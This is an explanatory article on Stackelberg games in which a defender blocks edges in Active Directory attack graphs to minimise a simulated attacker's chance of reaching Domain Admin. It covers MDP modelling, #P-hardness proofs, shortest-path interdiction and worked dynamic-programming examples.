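# Stackelberg games in which a defender configures an environment to minimise what a reinforcement-learning attacker can achieve

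## How the game is set up

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move first, and a second player, the follower, sees that move before choosing a reply. Security researchers like this order of moves because protective measures are usually visible long before anyone attacks them, so an intruder can watch a patrol or scan a network and plan around it. Here the leader is a defender who decides how to set up an environment, and the follower is an attacker who trains against it by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning by trial and error. The defender wants the set-up in which even the best attacker does badly. Most work directly on this problem concerns company networks that run on Microsoft Active Directory, which controls who may log in to what.

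In the older and better-known security games, the defender randomises. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe a defender who has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns the probabilities but not where the guards will stand on the day. If there are two equally valuable targets and one guard, a guard who stands openly at one target loses the other every time, while a guard who chooses by tossing a coin loses a target only half the time. A defender who configures a network usually cannot randomise in this way, because the company either revokes an access right or leaves it in place, and the attacker sees which. De Nittis and Trovò note that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the leader–follower solution coincides with the Nash equilibrium, where neither player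 gains by changing strategy alone. That result assumes randomised commitments, so it does not carry over to a defender who has to settle on one visible configuration and is therefore worse off for moving first.

### Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

The attacker's problem has many steps, and such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. A policy, written π, specifies which action to take in each state. Because chance affects the outcome, the same policy can earn different total rewards on different runs, so policies are usually judged by their expected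 total reward.

For a small MDP with known probabilities, one can compute the best policy exactly by working backwards from the final states. Reinforcement learning is used when there are too many states for that. The learner, or agent, starts with a poor policy, plays the MDP repeatedly, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Most of the attackers discussed here learn with two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes a state and outputs an action, while the critic takes a state and predicts the reward still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The defender can also use the critic to score configurations with little computation, as the search methods described later do.

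### The order of play and the objective

Goel, Neumann and colleagues (2023) combine these elements in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward*. The defender moves first, picking a configuration e from the set E that the budget allows. Each configuration gives the attacker a different MDP. The attacker observes e and trains a policy in the resulting MDP. The attacker then carries out the attack, and the reward it collects is the defender's loss.

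Write J(e, π) for the expected reward of policy π in configuration e. The achievable reward of a configuration is the most that any attacker policy can get there:

V*(e) = max over π of J(e, π)

A policy that attains this maximum is a best response to e. The defender looks for the configuration that makes the achievable reward as small as possible:

min over e in E of V*(e) = min over e in E of max over π of J(e, π)

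Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker plays a best response to each configuration the defender considers. Testing a changed network only against an attacker trained on the old one is therefore not enough. By definition, J(e, π) ≤ V*(e) for every policy π, so a trained attacker's true expected reward is at most the worst-case value. This means a weak attacker makes a configuration look safer than it is.

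In practice, the defender trains the attacker, in order to find out how bad things could get. A real intruder could not rehearse thousands of times on a live network, because the first detection would end the attempt. Goel and colleagues train their attacker in simulation, then run 5,000 simulated attacks to estimate its success rate. The trained policy represents an intruder who has already worked out a very good plan.

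Goel, Neumann and colleagues (2022) had already posed the Active Directory contest in *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program and Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation*, but in place of a reinforcement learner they used a neural network that approximated the backwards calculation. The 2023 paper recast the contest as a general game about configurable environments, in which the defender seeks the environment with "minimum achievable reward". Goel, Ward and colleagues (2025) extended both papers in a journal article, *Hardening Active Directory Graphs via Evolutionary Diversity Optimization-based Policies*, and gave fuller reasons for the modelling choices.

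### Active Directory as an attack graph

A directory service stores information about the users and machines on a network and makes it available to people and programs. Active Directory, Microsoft's set of such services, dates from Windows 2000. Its core service, according to Microsoft's *Describe the concept of directory services and Active Directory*, keeps records of the users and devices in a domain (roughly, the part of a network under one administration), verifies their credentials and defines their access rights. Microsoft has reported that 90% of Fortune 1000 companies use Active Directory, and the papers on this game repeat that figure.

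Active Directory is also a common target. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, attributes this partly to every ordinary user having enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses, and partly to complexity. Many organisations have thousands of users, computers and groups, connected by permissions in ways that nobody planned. Intruders commonly list all of these after they get in and, according to the agencies, sometimes end up understanding the network better than its owners do.

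The nodes of an attack graph are accounts, computers and groups. An edge runs from X to Y if someone who controls X may be able to reach Y through an existing access right or a known exploit. The experiments in the 2023 paper use three kinds of edge: MemberOf (an account belongs to a group), AdminTo (an account or group administers a computer) and HasSession (a user has logged in on a computer, so whoever controls it may be able to steal that user's credentials). For example, an intruder might trick a clerk into giving up a password. If the clerk belongs to a support group, the group administers a shared workstation, and a senior administrator is logged in there, the intruder may be able to reach the administrator's account by following three edges. Researchers call this an identity snowball attack.

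The highest level of access is Domain Admin (DA). Members of the Domain Admins group have administrative access to all users and computers in the domain, and an intruder who gains this access can get past other controls and read email, file servers and business applications. A real directory may have several DA accounts, which Goel and her co-authors merge into one destination node because an attacker needs to reach only one of them.

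BloodHound, the most popular tool for studying these graphs, finds the path from an entry point to DA with the fewest hops, and attackers and defenders both use it. Hop count is a crude measure, because a two-hop path past a closely monitored server may be a worse choice for an intruder than a five-hop path with little monitoring. The game therefore needs a way to represent the risk of detection.

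### What can happen on an edge

Each edge in the model therefore carries three probabilities, for success, failure and detection:

p_s + p_f + p_d = 1

An attempt that succeeds gives the attacker the node at the far end of the edge. One that fails closes that edge for good, but the attacker can try another. Detection, for example by an intrusion-detection system or live monitoring, ends the whole attack. Goel and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the example of an edge that requires cracking a password, where p_f is the probability that the password is too strong. The agencies' guide describes one such technique, called Kerberoasting, in which any user can request a ticket encrypted using a service account's password and then try to crack the password. The request looks much like ordinary traffic, so the probability of detection, p_d, should be low on such an edge, and p_f should depend almost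 entirely on the password.

The attacker keeps every captured node as a checkpoint and can start again from any of them. This makes the attacker much more capable than the one in an earlier model by Guo and colleagues, who follows a chosen path until detected or successful. A standard shortest-path algorithm solves that simpler problem. With checkpoints, the attacker has to plan what to do after each possible failure, and a route that often fails can still be attractive if it is unlikely to be detected and leaves useful checkpoints. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (Goel, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways an attack can end: the attacker reaches Domain Admin (DA), is detected, or runs out of edges to try.

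The contest is modelled as an MDP in which each state records whether the attacker has passed, failed on or not yet tried each edge. An action is an attempt on an untried edge that starts from a checkpoint. With m edges there are up to 3^m states, so the researchers first shrink the graph and treat a chain of edges with no branches as a single step. The 2022 paper gives an example of a chain of three edges, each with p_d = 0.1 and p_f = 0.2. The attacker gets through all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, fails somewhere along the chain with probability 0.2 + 0.14 + 0.098 = 0.438, and is detected with probability 0.219. Another route in the example also uses the third edge, so a failure there (probability 0.098) closes both routes and must lead to a different state from an earlier failure.

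The reward is 1 if the attacker reaches DA undetected and 0 otherwise. In this application, the achievable reward is therefore the best attacker's expected reward, which equals its probability of success.

A configuration is a choice of up to k edges for the defender to block. Blocking an edge raises its failure probability to 1. Goel and colleagues mention two ways to do this in a real network: revoking the access or putting it under surveillance. Surveillance fits the model poorly because it ought to raise p_d, whereas an attacker who tries a blocked edge in the model fails with no risk of exposure and moves on. A decoy, meaning a fake or monitored asset that reveals whoever touches it, would be a different kind of configuration.

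The defender has a budget because someone has to audit access logs before an access right can be removed safely, and some rights cannot be removed. In the 2023 experiments, the budget k is 5, and edges close to DA are less likely to be blockable than edges far from it.

In a made-up example, an attacker holds one account with two edges directly to DA. Edge A has p_s = 0.6, p_f = 0.1 and p_d = 0.3. Edge B has p_s = 0.5, p_f = 0.45 and p_d = 0.05. The defender can block one edge.

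| Configuration | Attacker tries A first | Attacker tries B first | Achievable reward V*(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| A blocked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B blocked | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With nothing blocked, the best attacker starts with B, although A is more likely to work on a single try. A failure on B usually leaves the attacker able to try A, which gives a total success probability of 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.77. A is noisy, and a failure there seldom leaves a second chance. Blocking A lowers the attacker's success probability to 0.50, while blocking B lowers it only to 0.60, though a defender who watched this attacker might choose B because it is attacked first. An attacker who had only learned to try A first would succeed with probability 0.65 on the open network, so a defender relying on that figure would underestimate the risk by 12 percentage points.

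This kind of table is impractical for real graphs. With 100 blockable edges and a budget of 5, there are about 75 million ways to use the whole budget, and even the value of a single configuration is hard to compute, as the next section explains.

### What the model takes for granted

The model has one attacker, who gets one attempt, and detection ends the game. A real company that removes one intruder may face another the following week. If the best attack succeeds 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 64%. The ranking of configurations might stay the same with repeated attempts, but the single-attempt success rate does not measure a company's risk over a year.

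The game assumes that the defender knows the attacker's entry points. The 2023 experiments use 20 starting points, chosen from 40 nodes far from Domain Admin (DA). In practice, phishing can compromise accounts outside that list, and a configuration tuned to those 20 is not guaranteed to work against an attacker who starts elsewhere.

The probabilities are known too, which I would call the strongest assumption of the lot if the others were not competing for the title.

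Real directories are too sensitive to share, so Goel and colleagues generated artificial ones and drew the failure and detection probabilities at random, in one variant uniformly between 0 and 0.2. The choice of what to block can depend on these placeholder values. In the example above, the defender should block B if edge A works 45% of the time instead of 60%. The calculation also multiplies probabilities along a path, which assumes that the outcomes on different edges are independent. That assumption would fail for a company that enforces strong passwords either everywhere or nowhere.

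The two sides' interests are exactly opposed. The security games that De Nittis and Trovò survey allow the attacker and the defender to value a target differently, but here a single score measures both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. An intruder who steals everything on a file server without reaching DA therefore scores 0, even though the six agencies warn that service accounts and other lesser targets often give significant access. Blocking an edge uses one unit of the defender's budget, however many employees relied on it. Goel and colleagues leave a proper account of the trade-off between security and usability to future work. The defender also assumes that the attacker plays a best response, which is a cautious assumption. Work on poachers often replaces it with a statistical model of how people actually choose.

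Finally, the configuration stays fixed while the attack runs. In the model, nobody resets a password after a suspicious failure, joins the company or changes jobs. The agencies report that sophisticated intruders may persist inside Active Directory for months or even years, and permissions rarely stay the same for that long. The 2025 journal article lists networks that change over time as a next step. It also defends the assumption that the attacker sees the configuration, arguing that a scanning tool called SharpHound can reveal which edges are blocked. A later section discusses this claim.

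## What has been proved about the defender's problem

### The worst-case reward, exactly

The defender's problem involves three distinct quantities: J(e, π), the expected reward of policy π in configuration e; V*(e), the expected reward of the best policy in e; and the minimum of V*(e) over all configurations. On an Active Directory graph, each is a probability of reaching Domain Admin (DA).

In every configuration e, some policy attains V*(e). The attacker tries each edge at most once, so an attack on a graph with m edges ends after at most m attempts, and only finitely many plans exist. Choosing between plans at random does not help the attacker, because an average of scores cannot exceed the highest of them. The worst-case reward of the game is min over e in E of V*(e), and at least one configuration attains this minimum because E is finite.

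Neither J(e, π) nor the minimum of V* over all configurations can exceed V*(e), but either of the two can be the larger. Suppose a trained attacker scores 0.40 in the configuration the defender chose. A better attacker might reach 0.55 there, while another configuration might have held every attacker to 0.35. The 0.40 then understates what an attacker can achieve in the chosen configuration and overstates the lowest value the defender could have reached within the budget. A weak attacker causes the first error and a weak search over configurations causes the second, and the two can partly cancel out in the reported number.

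### Ties, and the cost of moving first

An attacker often has several best responses to the same configuration, and in a general Stackelberg game the choice among them can matter a great deal to the defender. For example, an intruder might value a payroll server and a test server equally, while the company would far rather lose the test server. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes two conventions for such ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and in a weak one the attacker breaks them against the defender.

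In a zero-sum game, both conventions give the same value, because every best response to e earns the attacker V*(e) and the defender loses the same amount. However, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), deployed security games are not zero-sum.

The order of moves does matter. For any J whatsoever,

max over π of min over e of J(e, π) ≤ min over e of max over π of J(e, π)

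On the left the attacker commits to a policy and the defender picks the configuration that suits it worst. On the right the defender commits first, as in this game. To prove the inequality, take any configuration e′ and any policy π′. Then

min over e of J(e, π′) ≤ J(e′, π′) ≤ max over π of J(e′, π)

The left end does not depend on e′ and the right end does not depend on π′, so the largest possible left end is no greater than the smallest possible right end. A defender who has to show a fixed configuration may therefore lose by moving first and can never gain.

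A small network illustrates the loss. An intruder can go up to node 1 or down to node 2, with a 0.1 probability of detection either way. From each node, one further edge leads to DA and always works unless blocked, and the defender must block one of these two edges. An attacker who sees the block goes the other way and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the attacker instead had to announce a plan first, such as "up, and then down if that fails", the defender would block the upper route. The attacker would then risk detection twice and succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reverse plan gives the same result. The attacker's chance of success is therefore nine percentage points higher when the defender has to show the configuration first. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, this difference disappears in finite games in which both sides can randomise. A later section covers defenders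 who can.

### Three edges and one block

The value of a configuration also depends on what the attacker may do after a failure. Take a network in which three separate edges lead straight from the entry point to DA. Their probabilities of success, failure and detection are:

- a = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)
- b = (0.5, 0.5, 0)
- c = (0.55, 0, 0.45)

The defender can block one edge, which leaves two. A committed attacker tries only one of them. An adaptive attacker, as in the model of Goel and her co-authors, may try the other after an undetected failure. The value to the adaptive attacker of trying the edges in a given order is the first edge's success probability, plus its failure probability times the second edge's success probability.

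| Edge blocked | One order | The other order | Adaptive attacker achieves | Committed attacker achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, then c: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775 | c, then b: 0.55 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.775 | larger of 0.5 and 0.55 = 0.55 |
| b | a, then c: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.61 | c, then a: 0.55 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.61 | larger of 0.5 and 0.55 = 0.55 |
| c | b, then a: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | a, then b: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.75 | larger of 0.5 and 0.5 = 0.50 |

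A defender who assumes that the attacker is committed blocks c, expecting to limit the attacker's probability of success to 0.50. An adaptive attacker then succeeds with probability 0.75. Blocking b would have limited the adaptive attacker to 0.61.

With nothing blocked, the adaptive attacker tries b, then a, then c, and succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.805. Blocking c lowers this probability by 5.5 percentage points, while blocking b lowers it by 19.5. Under the committed model, blocking b appears worthless because the attacker uses c instead and still succeeds with probability 0.55. That calculation omits the fact that the attacker can try b first without risk of exposure and succeed half the time.

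For edges side by side like these, a simple rule gives the best order. Write s for an edge's success probability and f for its failure probability. Trying edge i before edge j is better when s_i + f_i × s_j is greater than s_j + f_j × s_i, which rearranges to

s_i / (1 − f_i) > s_j / (1 − f_j)

The ratio is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given that it ends the attack. It is 1 for b, 0.625 for a and 0.55 for c. The attacker can therefore solve its problem by sorting the attempts by this ratio.

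An adaptive attacker can always imitate a committed one by giving up after the first failure, so the committed model never overstates the risk, but it can badly understate it. If ten parallel edges each succeed with probability 0.1 and otherwise fail unnoticed, a committed attacker succeeds with probability 0.1 and an adaptive one with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. If every failed attempt led to detection, the attacker would never get a second try and the two models would give the same result. The choice between them therefore depends on how often failed attempts go unnoticed. Most could go unnoticed on a network where intruders crack stolen password data on their own machines.

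### Why the attacker's best policy is hard to compute

Sorting no longer works once routes branch and share edges, and Goel and her co-authors have proved that a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They announced the results in 2022 but omitted the proofs for lack of space. The proofs appear in Goel's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023), and again in the 2025 journal article.

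The results concern a class of counting problems called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). The class NP contains yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is easy to check. #P contains the corresponding questions about how many solutions there are. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any solution exists, and it is probably much harder. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Nobody has proved that fast methods for #P-hard problems are impossible, but hardly anyone expects to find one.

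The starting point is a theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1979. It concerns a directed graph with two marked nodes, s and t, in which each edge is kept or deleted by the toss of a fair coin. Computing the probability that a path from s to t remains is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class #P. With m edges there are 2^m equally likely outcomes, so the probability is the number of outcomes that leave a path, divided by 2^m. For example, if the graph consists of two separate routes of two edges each, 7 of the 16 outcomes leave a path.

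Goel and colleagues turn this into an attack by giving every edge a failure probability of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0. Each edge's outcome can be treated as decided before the attack begins. Since the attacker can't be detected, it can try every edge it reaches, so the attack succeeds exactly when the working edges contain a path from s to t. The attacker's success probability is therefore Valiant's probability, and computing it is #P-hard.

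The attacker's best policy here is simply to keep trying edges until none is left. Working out how often that policy succeeds is hard, but this alone does not show that the best policy is hard to find.

So in the proof of the second theorem, the attacker has to make a choice. The proof uses the up-and-down network from above, with a 0.1 probability of detection on each of the two first steps. The upper branch now passes through an arbitrary coin-toss network from s to t, which succeeds with probability u, and then on to DA. The lower branch ends in a single edge, which fails harmlessly with probability c and succeeds with probability d = 1 − c.

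Once on a branch, the attacker should exhaust it before going elsewhere, because trying it carries no further risk while switching does. That leaves two candidate policies:

- up first: 0.9 × (u + (1 − u) × 0.9 × d) = 0.9u + 0.81d − 0.81ud
- down first: 0.9 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.9 × u) = 0.9d + 0.81u − 0.81ud

The difference is 0.09 × (u − d), so the attacker should go up first exactly when u is greater than d. (The thesis and the article both call these two quantities failure rates. The formulas are correct only if they are success probabilities, and read that way the proof goes through.)

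Suppose someone had a fast program that gives the attacker's best policy on any graph. Running it on this network shows whether u is above or below d, and d can be set to any value by changing c. Since u is a count of outcomes divided by 2^m, a binary search will find it. In the four-edge example, u is one of 0/16, 1/16 and so on up to 16/16. When d is 8.5/16, the best policy goes down first, so u is at most 8/16. The policy goes up first when d is 4.5/16 and again when d is 6.5/16, so u is at least 7/16. It goes down first when d is 7.5/16, so u must be 7/16.

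Each run roughly halves the range, so a network with 100 edges needs only about 101 runs, even though it has more than 10^30 outcomes. A fast program for the attacker's policy would therefore give a fast program for Valiant's counting problem, and hence for every problem in #P. The search uses only the attacker's first move, so choosing that move is #P-hard on its own.

### One block is enough

The same network extends the argument to the defender's problem. Suppose only two edges are blockable, the one from t to DA at the end of the upper branch and the one from node 2 to DA at the end of the lower branch, and the defender has a budget of one. Blocking the upper edge leaves the attacker the lower branch, worth 0.9d, while blocking the lower edge leaves the upper branch, worth 0.9u. The defender should therefore block the upper edge when u is greater than d and the lower edge when d is greater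 than u. The attacker's choice between up and down depends on the same comparison, so a fast method for solving the defender's problem could be used to run the same binary search.

Computing the attacker's success probability under the best defence is just as hard. When d = 1, the defender blocks the lower edge and the attacker succeeds with probability 0.9u. Dividing this probability by 0.9 gives u, which determines the count.

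The defender in this proof has only two options worth comparing, so the difficulty lies in working out the value of a single configuration. The proof does not depend on the large number of possible configurations, which the previous section gave as about 75 million for a modest case.

### The committed attacker and shortest paths

A committed attacker's best path is easy to compute. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, study an attacker who picks an entry node and one path to DA and stays on it. The path succeeds only if every edge on it does, so its success probability is the product of the edges' success probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so if each edge has length −ln(s), where s is its success probability, the path most likely to succeed is the shortest one. Dijkstra's algorithm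 finds it quickly even on large graphs.

For example, a path of two edges that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has length 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328. A single edge that succeeds with probability 0.7 has length 0.357. The two-edge path is shorter and more likely to succeed, with probability 0.72 compared with 0.70. A blocked edge has a success probability of 0, so its length is infinite.

In shortest-path interdiction, a problem from operations research, the defender removes a limited number of edges to make the shortest path as long as possible. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, wrote this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They also developed methods that split the problem into parts, and these ran orders of magnitude faster than solving the program directly.

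The problem is still NP-hard. With a budget of one, a defender could try every edge, using one shortest-path computation for each, which is manageable even on a graph with 45,780 edges. With larger budgets, there are soon too many combinations to try. The problem is easier when the budget limits the blocks at each node instead of the total across the network. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (2020) credits Khachiyan and colleagues with an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm that solves this version efficiently. For a single overall budget, the same researchers proved limits on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best result.

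Choosing which edges to block is hard because blocking one may be useless unless another is blocked too. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, give an example in which three entry nodes all lead to node 3, which has two onward routes to DA. Each hop succeeds with probability 0.95, and the attacker starts at a random entry node. A defender who can block two edges and picks the best single edge each time will cut off two of the entry nodes, because blocking only one onward route achieves nothing. The attacker can still get through from the third entry node, so the average success probability is about 0.29. Blocking both onward routes would have reduced it to zero.

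The 2021 paper also shows that the short attack paths found in practice do not make the problem easy. In this version of the game, where chance chooses among several entry nodes, the problem is W[1]-hard in the budget even when no attack path exceeds a fixed length. This means there is probably no algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the budget but only moderately with the size of the network. The 2022 paper shows that the version in which the attacker chooses the entry node remains NP-hard under the same restriction on path length.

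Guo and colleagues have such an algorithm if the number of entry nodes is also small. It picks a shortest path from some entry node and branches on the defender's options, which are to block an edge on that path or to give up on improving that node. Repeating this step covers every defence worth considering. For paths of at most l edges, a budget of b and s entry nodes, the number of cases is at most of the order of l^b times the number of ways to choose b items from b + s − 1. With l = 6 and b = 5, one entry node gives 7,776 cases. Twenty entry nodes give about 330 million, each of which requires a pass through the graph. This is a worst-case bound and many graphs need less, but it shows that a problem described as "tractable" can still require a great deal of computation.

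### What hardness means for a particular network

These theorems all concern methods that must work on every graph. The #P-hardness proof requires an arbitrary coin-toss network between s and t, but a company directory that follows the organisation chart has a very different structure. Guo and his co-authors describe typical Active Directory graphs as trees with some extra edges for security exceptions. In their committed-attacker game, choosing the best single edge at each step is optimal on an exact tree, and a few extra edges need not make the problem much harder.

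Experiments by Guo and colleagues in 2022 support this for the committed attacker. On a synthetic graph with 12,001 nodes, an integer program that exploits the graph's structure found the optimal five blocks in an average of 0.06 seconds. Another exact method, designed for graphs that are close to trees in a more general sense, took over four hours on the same task. The NP-hard problem was therefore easy to solve on these graphs, but only with the right method. With ten blocks, the optimal defence held the attacker to 0.117, whereas the obvious shortcut of choosing one edge at a time left 0.376, more than three times as much. Because the graphs were synthetic, the timings are evidence about real directories only to the extent that the generated graphs resemble them.

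This speed does not automatically carry over to the adaptive attacker, against whom even one configuration is hard to evaluate. Shrinking the graph makes some small cases exactly solvable, as the next section describes.

The proofs also establish #P-hardness only for the exact problem, which does not rule out good approximate defences. In the coin-toss network used in the proofs, small errors matter little. Ten thousand simulated runs would estimate u with a standard error of at most 0.005. The attacker or defender would then choose wrongly only if u and d were close together, when a wrong choice makes little difference. The defender's loss is 0.9 times the difference between u and d, so a difference of 0.01 produces a loss of less than one percentage point. Small errors may matter more in other networks, and a simulation measures only a policy that someone has already thought of.

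A defender can also bound the achievable reward without computing it. The best committed attack gives a lower bound, since an adaptive attacker can copy it. Assuming that detection only closes the edge and never ends the attack gives an upper bound. The attacker then succeeds whenever the working edges contain a path to DA, and sampling can estimate how often they do. In the three-edge example with b blocked, the lower bound is 0.55, the true value is 0.61 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.775. With a or c blocked, the upper bound equals the true value, because the attacker can start with b and risks nothing until the last try. Both bounds depend only on the edges' success probabilities. If those are fixed, the true value moves away from the lower bound and towards the upper bound as more failed attempts go unnoticed.

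## Small cases solved exactly

The backwards calculation for small MDPs is called dynamic programming. It stores each state's value so that no state has to be worked out twice, and on a small enough graph it gives the achievable reward exactly.

### The attacker's calculation

In the Active Directory game, each state marks every route as succeeded (S), failed (F) or untried (?). Write f(s) for the probability that the best attacker reaches Domain Admin (DA) from state s. This is 1 if a route into DA has succeeded and 0 if the attacker has nothing left to try. For every other state, the Bellman recursion gives

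f(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of Pr(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

Here a is an untried route from a node the attacker holds, and s′ is a possible next state. Detection is worth 0 to the attacker, so it adds nothing to the sum.

### Non-splitting paths and block-worthy edges

The routes are unbranched chains of edges, which Guo and colleagues introduced as non-splitting paths. Each path starts at an entry node or a branching node, takes one of the outgoing edges, and then follows the only way onward until it reaches DA or another branching node. An attacker who stops partway has risked detection to reach a node whose only way onward is the rest of the same path. Goel and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose among whole paths, each treated as a single step, which cuts the number of states from 3^(edges) to 3^(non-splitting paths).

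The defender's options shrink too, because one block closes a path. On each path the defender needs to consider only the block-worthy edge, the blockable edge furthest along it. That edge is the best choice because paths can merge, and a block placed after they merge closes all of them.

The number of paths depends on how many edges the graph has beyond those of a tree. In a tree that leads to DA, each node has exactly one way onward. If the graph has h extra edges and t branching nodes, the branching nodes have t + h outgoing edges in total. Each of those edges and each of the s entry nodes starts at most one path, so there are at most s + t + h paths and at most s + t + h block-worthy edges. Since t cannot exceed h, a graph with 20 entry nodes and 10 extra edges has at most 40 paths, regardless of how many nodes the tree contains.

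### A network with six edges

A made-up network has one entry node, three other nodes (a, b and g) besides DA, and four non-splitting paths:

- Route 1: entry → a → b
- Route 2: entry → g → DA
- Route 3: b → DA
- Route 4: b → g → DA

Every edge succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and leads to detection with probability 0.1. A two-edge route therefore succeeds with probability 0.49, fails on its first edge with probability 0.2 and fails on its second with probability 0.14. Routes 2 and 4 share the edge from g to DA, so a failure there blocks both routes. If route 1 fails, the attacker cannot reach b, so routes 3 and 4 also count as failed.

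Marking routes instead of edges reduces the number of combinations from 3^6 = 729 to 3^4 = 81, of which only 13 can arise before the attacker wins. The table presents the most important ones in backward order.

| Routes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Best next route | f(s) |
|---|---|---|
| S, F, F, ? | 4 | 0.49 |
| S, F, ?, F | 3 | 0.70 |
| S, F, ?, ? | 3 | 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.798 |
| S, ?, F, ? | 2 or 4 | 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.588 |
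| S, ?, ?, ? | 3 | 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.588 = 0.818 |
| F, ?, F, F | 2 | 0.49 |
| ?, F, ?, F | 1 | 0.49 × 0.70 = 0.343 |
| ?, F, ?, ? | 1 | 0.49 × 0.798 = 0.391 |
| ?, ?, ?, ? | 2 | 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.391 + 0.14 × 0.343 = 0.616 |

On the open network, the best attacker starts with route 2 and succeeds with probability 0.616. Starting with route 1 would give 0.49 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.49 = 0.567.

Suppose the defender can block one edge, and every edge except b → DA is blockable. The block-worthy edges are a → b on route 1 and g → DA on routes 2 and 4, so the defender has two plans to compare instead of five. A block marks routes as failed before the attack begins. Blocking a → b starts the attacker in state F, ?, F, F, worth 0.49. Blocking g → DA starts it in state ?, F, ?, F, worth 0.343, so this block is optimal. Both values are already in the table. Blocking the earlier edge from the entry to g would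 close only route 2 and leave the attacker with 0.391.

On a larger graph, the defender evaluates every set of k block-worthy edges in the same way and keeps the set with the lowest value. Thirty block-worthy edges and a budget of five give 142,506 plans. Many of these plans lead to the same later states, so the defender can reuse a stored value for several plans.

### Why 100 paths are too many

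A hundred non-splitting paths give 3^100 possible states, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that processed a billion states per second would need about 10^31 years to get through them all.

Most of those combinations can never occur, so the program can skip them, but too many remain. If the attacker holds a node with 50 untried routes leading out of it, any subset of them may have failed by the time the attacker makes its next choice. That alone gives 2^50 states, about 10^15, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take nine petabytes.

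The largest Active Directory graphs that Goel and colleagues solved exactly in 2022 represent networks of 500 computers. Their R500 graph has 1,493 nodes and 3,456 edges, but only 105 of the nodes have a path to DA, so most of the graph was removed before the calculation started. They then ran the dynamic program and tried every blocking plan with a budget of five, but they do not report how long this took. Their next graph, with 1,000 computers and 8,814 edges, was too large for the dynamic program, both then and when they returned to the problem in 2025 with a different neural network.

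### Attack plans as constraints

Older research avoids listing the defender's options one by one. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) models the attacker as a classical planner. The attacker starts with a set of facts that are true, such as having a boot disc. Each action requires certain facts to be true and changes others, and the attacker looks for a sequence of actions that reaches valuable goals at low cost. In one example, the attacker can make an ID card, break into a building and start a machine from the disc.

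The defender buys mitigations, each of which removes some of the attacker's actions. The attacker then computes the best plan using the actions that remain. The game need not be zero-sum, because the attacker pays for actions and the defender pays for mitigations.

It is difficult to fit the attacker's maximisation inside the defender's optimisation. Letchford and Vorobeychik write the whole game as one integer program that chooses the mitigations and the attacker's plan together. Without further constraints, the solution would contain whichever attack plan was best for the defender. They therefore add a constraint for every possible attack plan, which requires the chosen plan to be worth at least as much to the attacker as that alternative, unless a mitigation has disabled the alternative.

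The number of plans is exponential in the number of actions, so the constraints have to be added gradually:

1. Solve the program with only the plans found so far, starting from none.
2. Compute the attacker's best reply to the mitigations it has chosen.
3. If that reply is worth more to the attacker than the program assumed, add it as a constraint and solve again.
4. Otherwise stop, because the mitigations are optimal.

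The loop must end because the number of plans is finite. Step 2 doesn't need the best reply each time, since any reply better than the assumed one makes progress. A fast heuristic planner can therefore find most of the replies, as long as an exact planner checks the final answer.

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested this on 20 problems from a 2006 planning competition, ranging from 46 attacker actions and one goal to 490 actions and 27 goals. With an exact planner in every round, most of the problems were infeasible to solve. With the heuristic planner, all but one took between 10 and 100 seconds, which is fast for a PSPACE-complete problem. Such problems are thought to be harder than any in NP.

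Oddly, solving the whole game was many orders of magnitude faster than computing the attacker's best plan on an undefended system. Letchford and Vorobeychik explain that the first round of mitigations already removes so many actions that the remaining planning problem is easy. In these tests the defender could buy as many mitigations as were worth their price. A defender limited to five might leave the attacker a much harder planning problem, and the game might then take much longer to solve.

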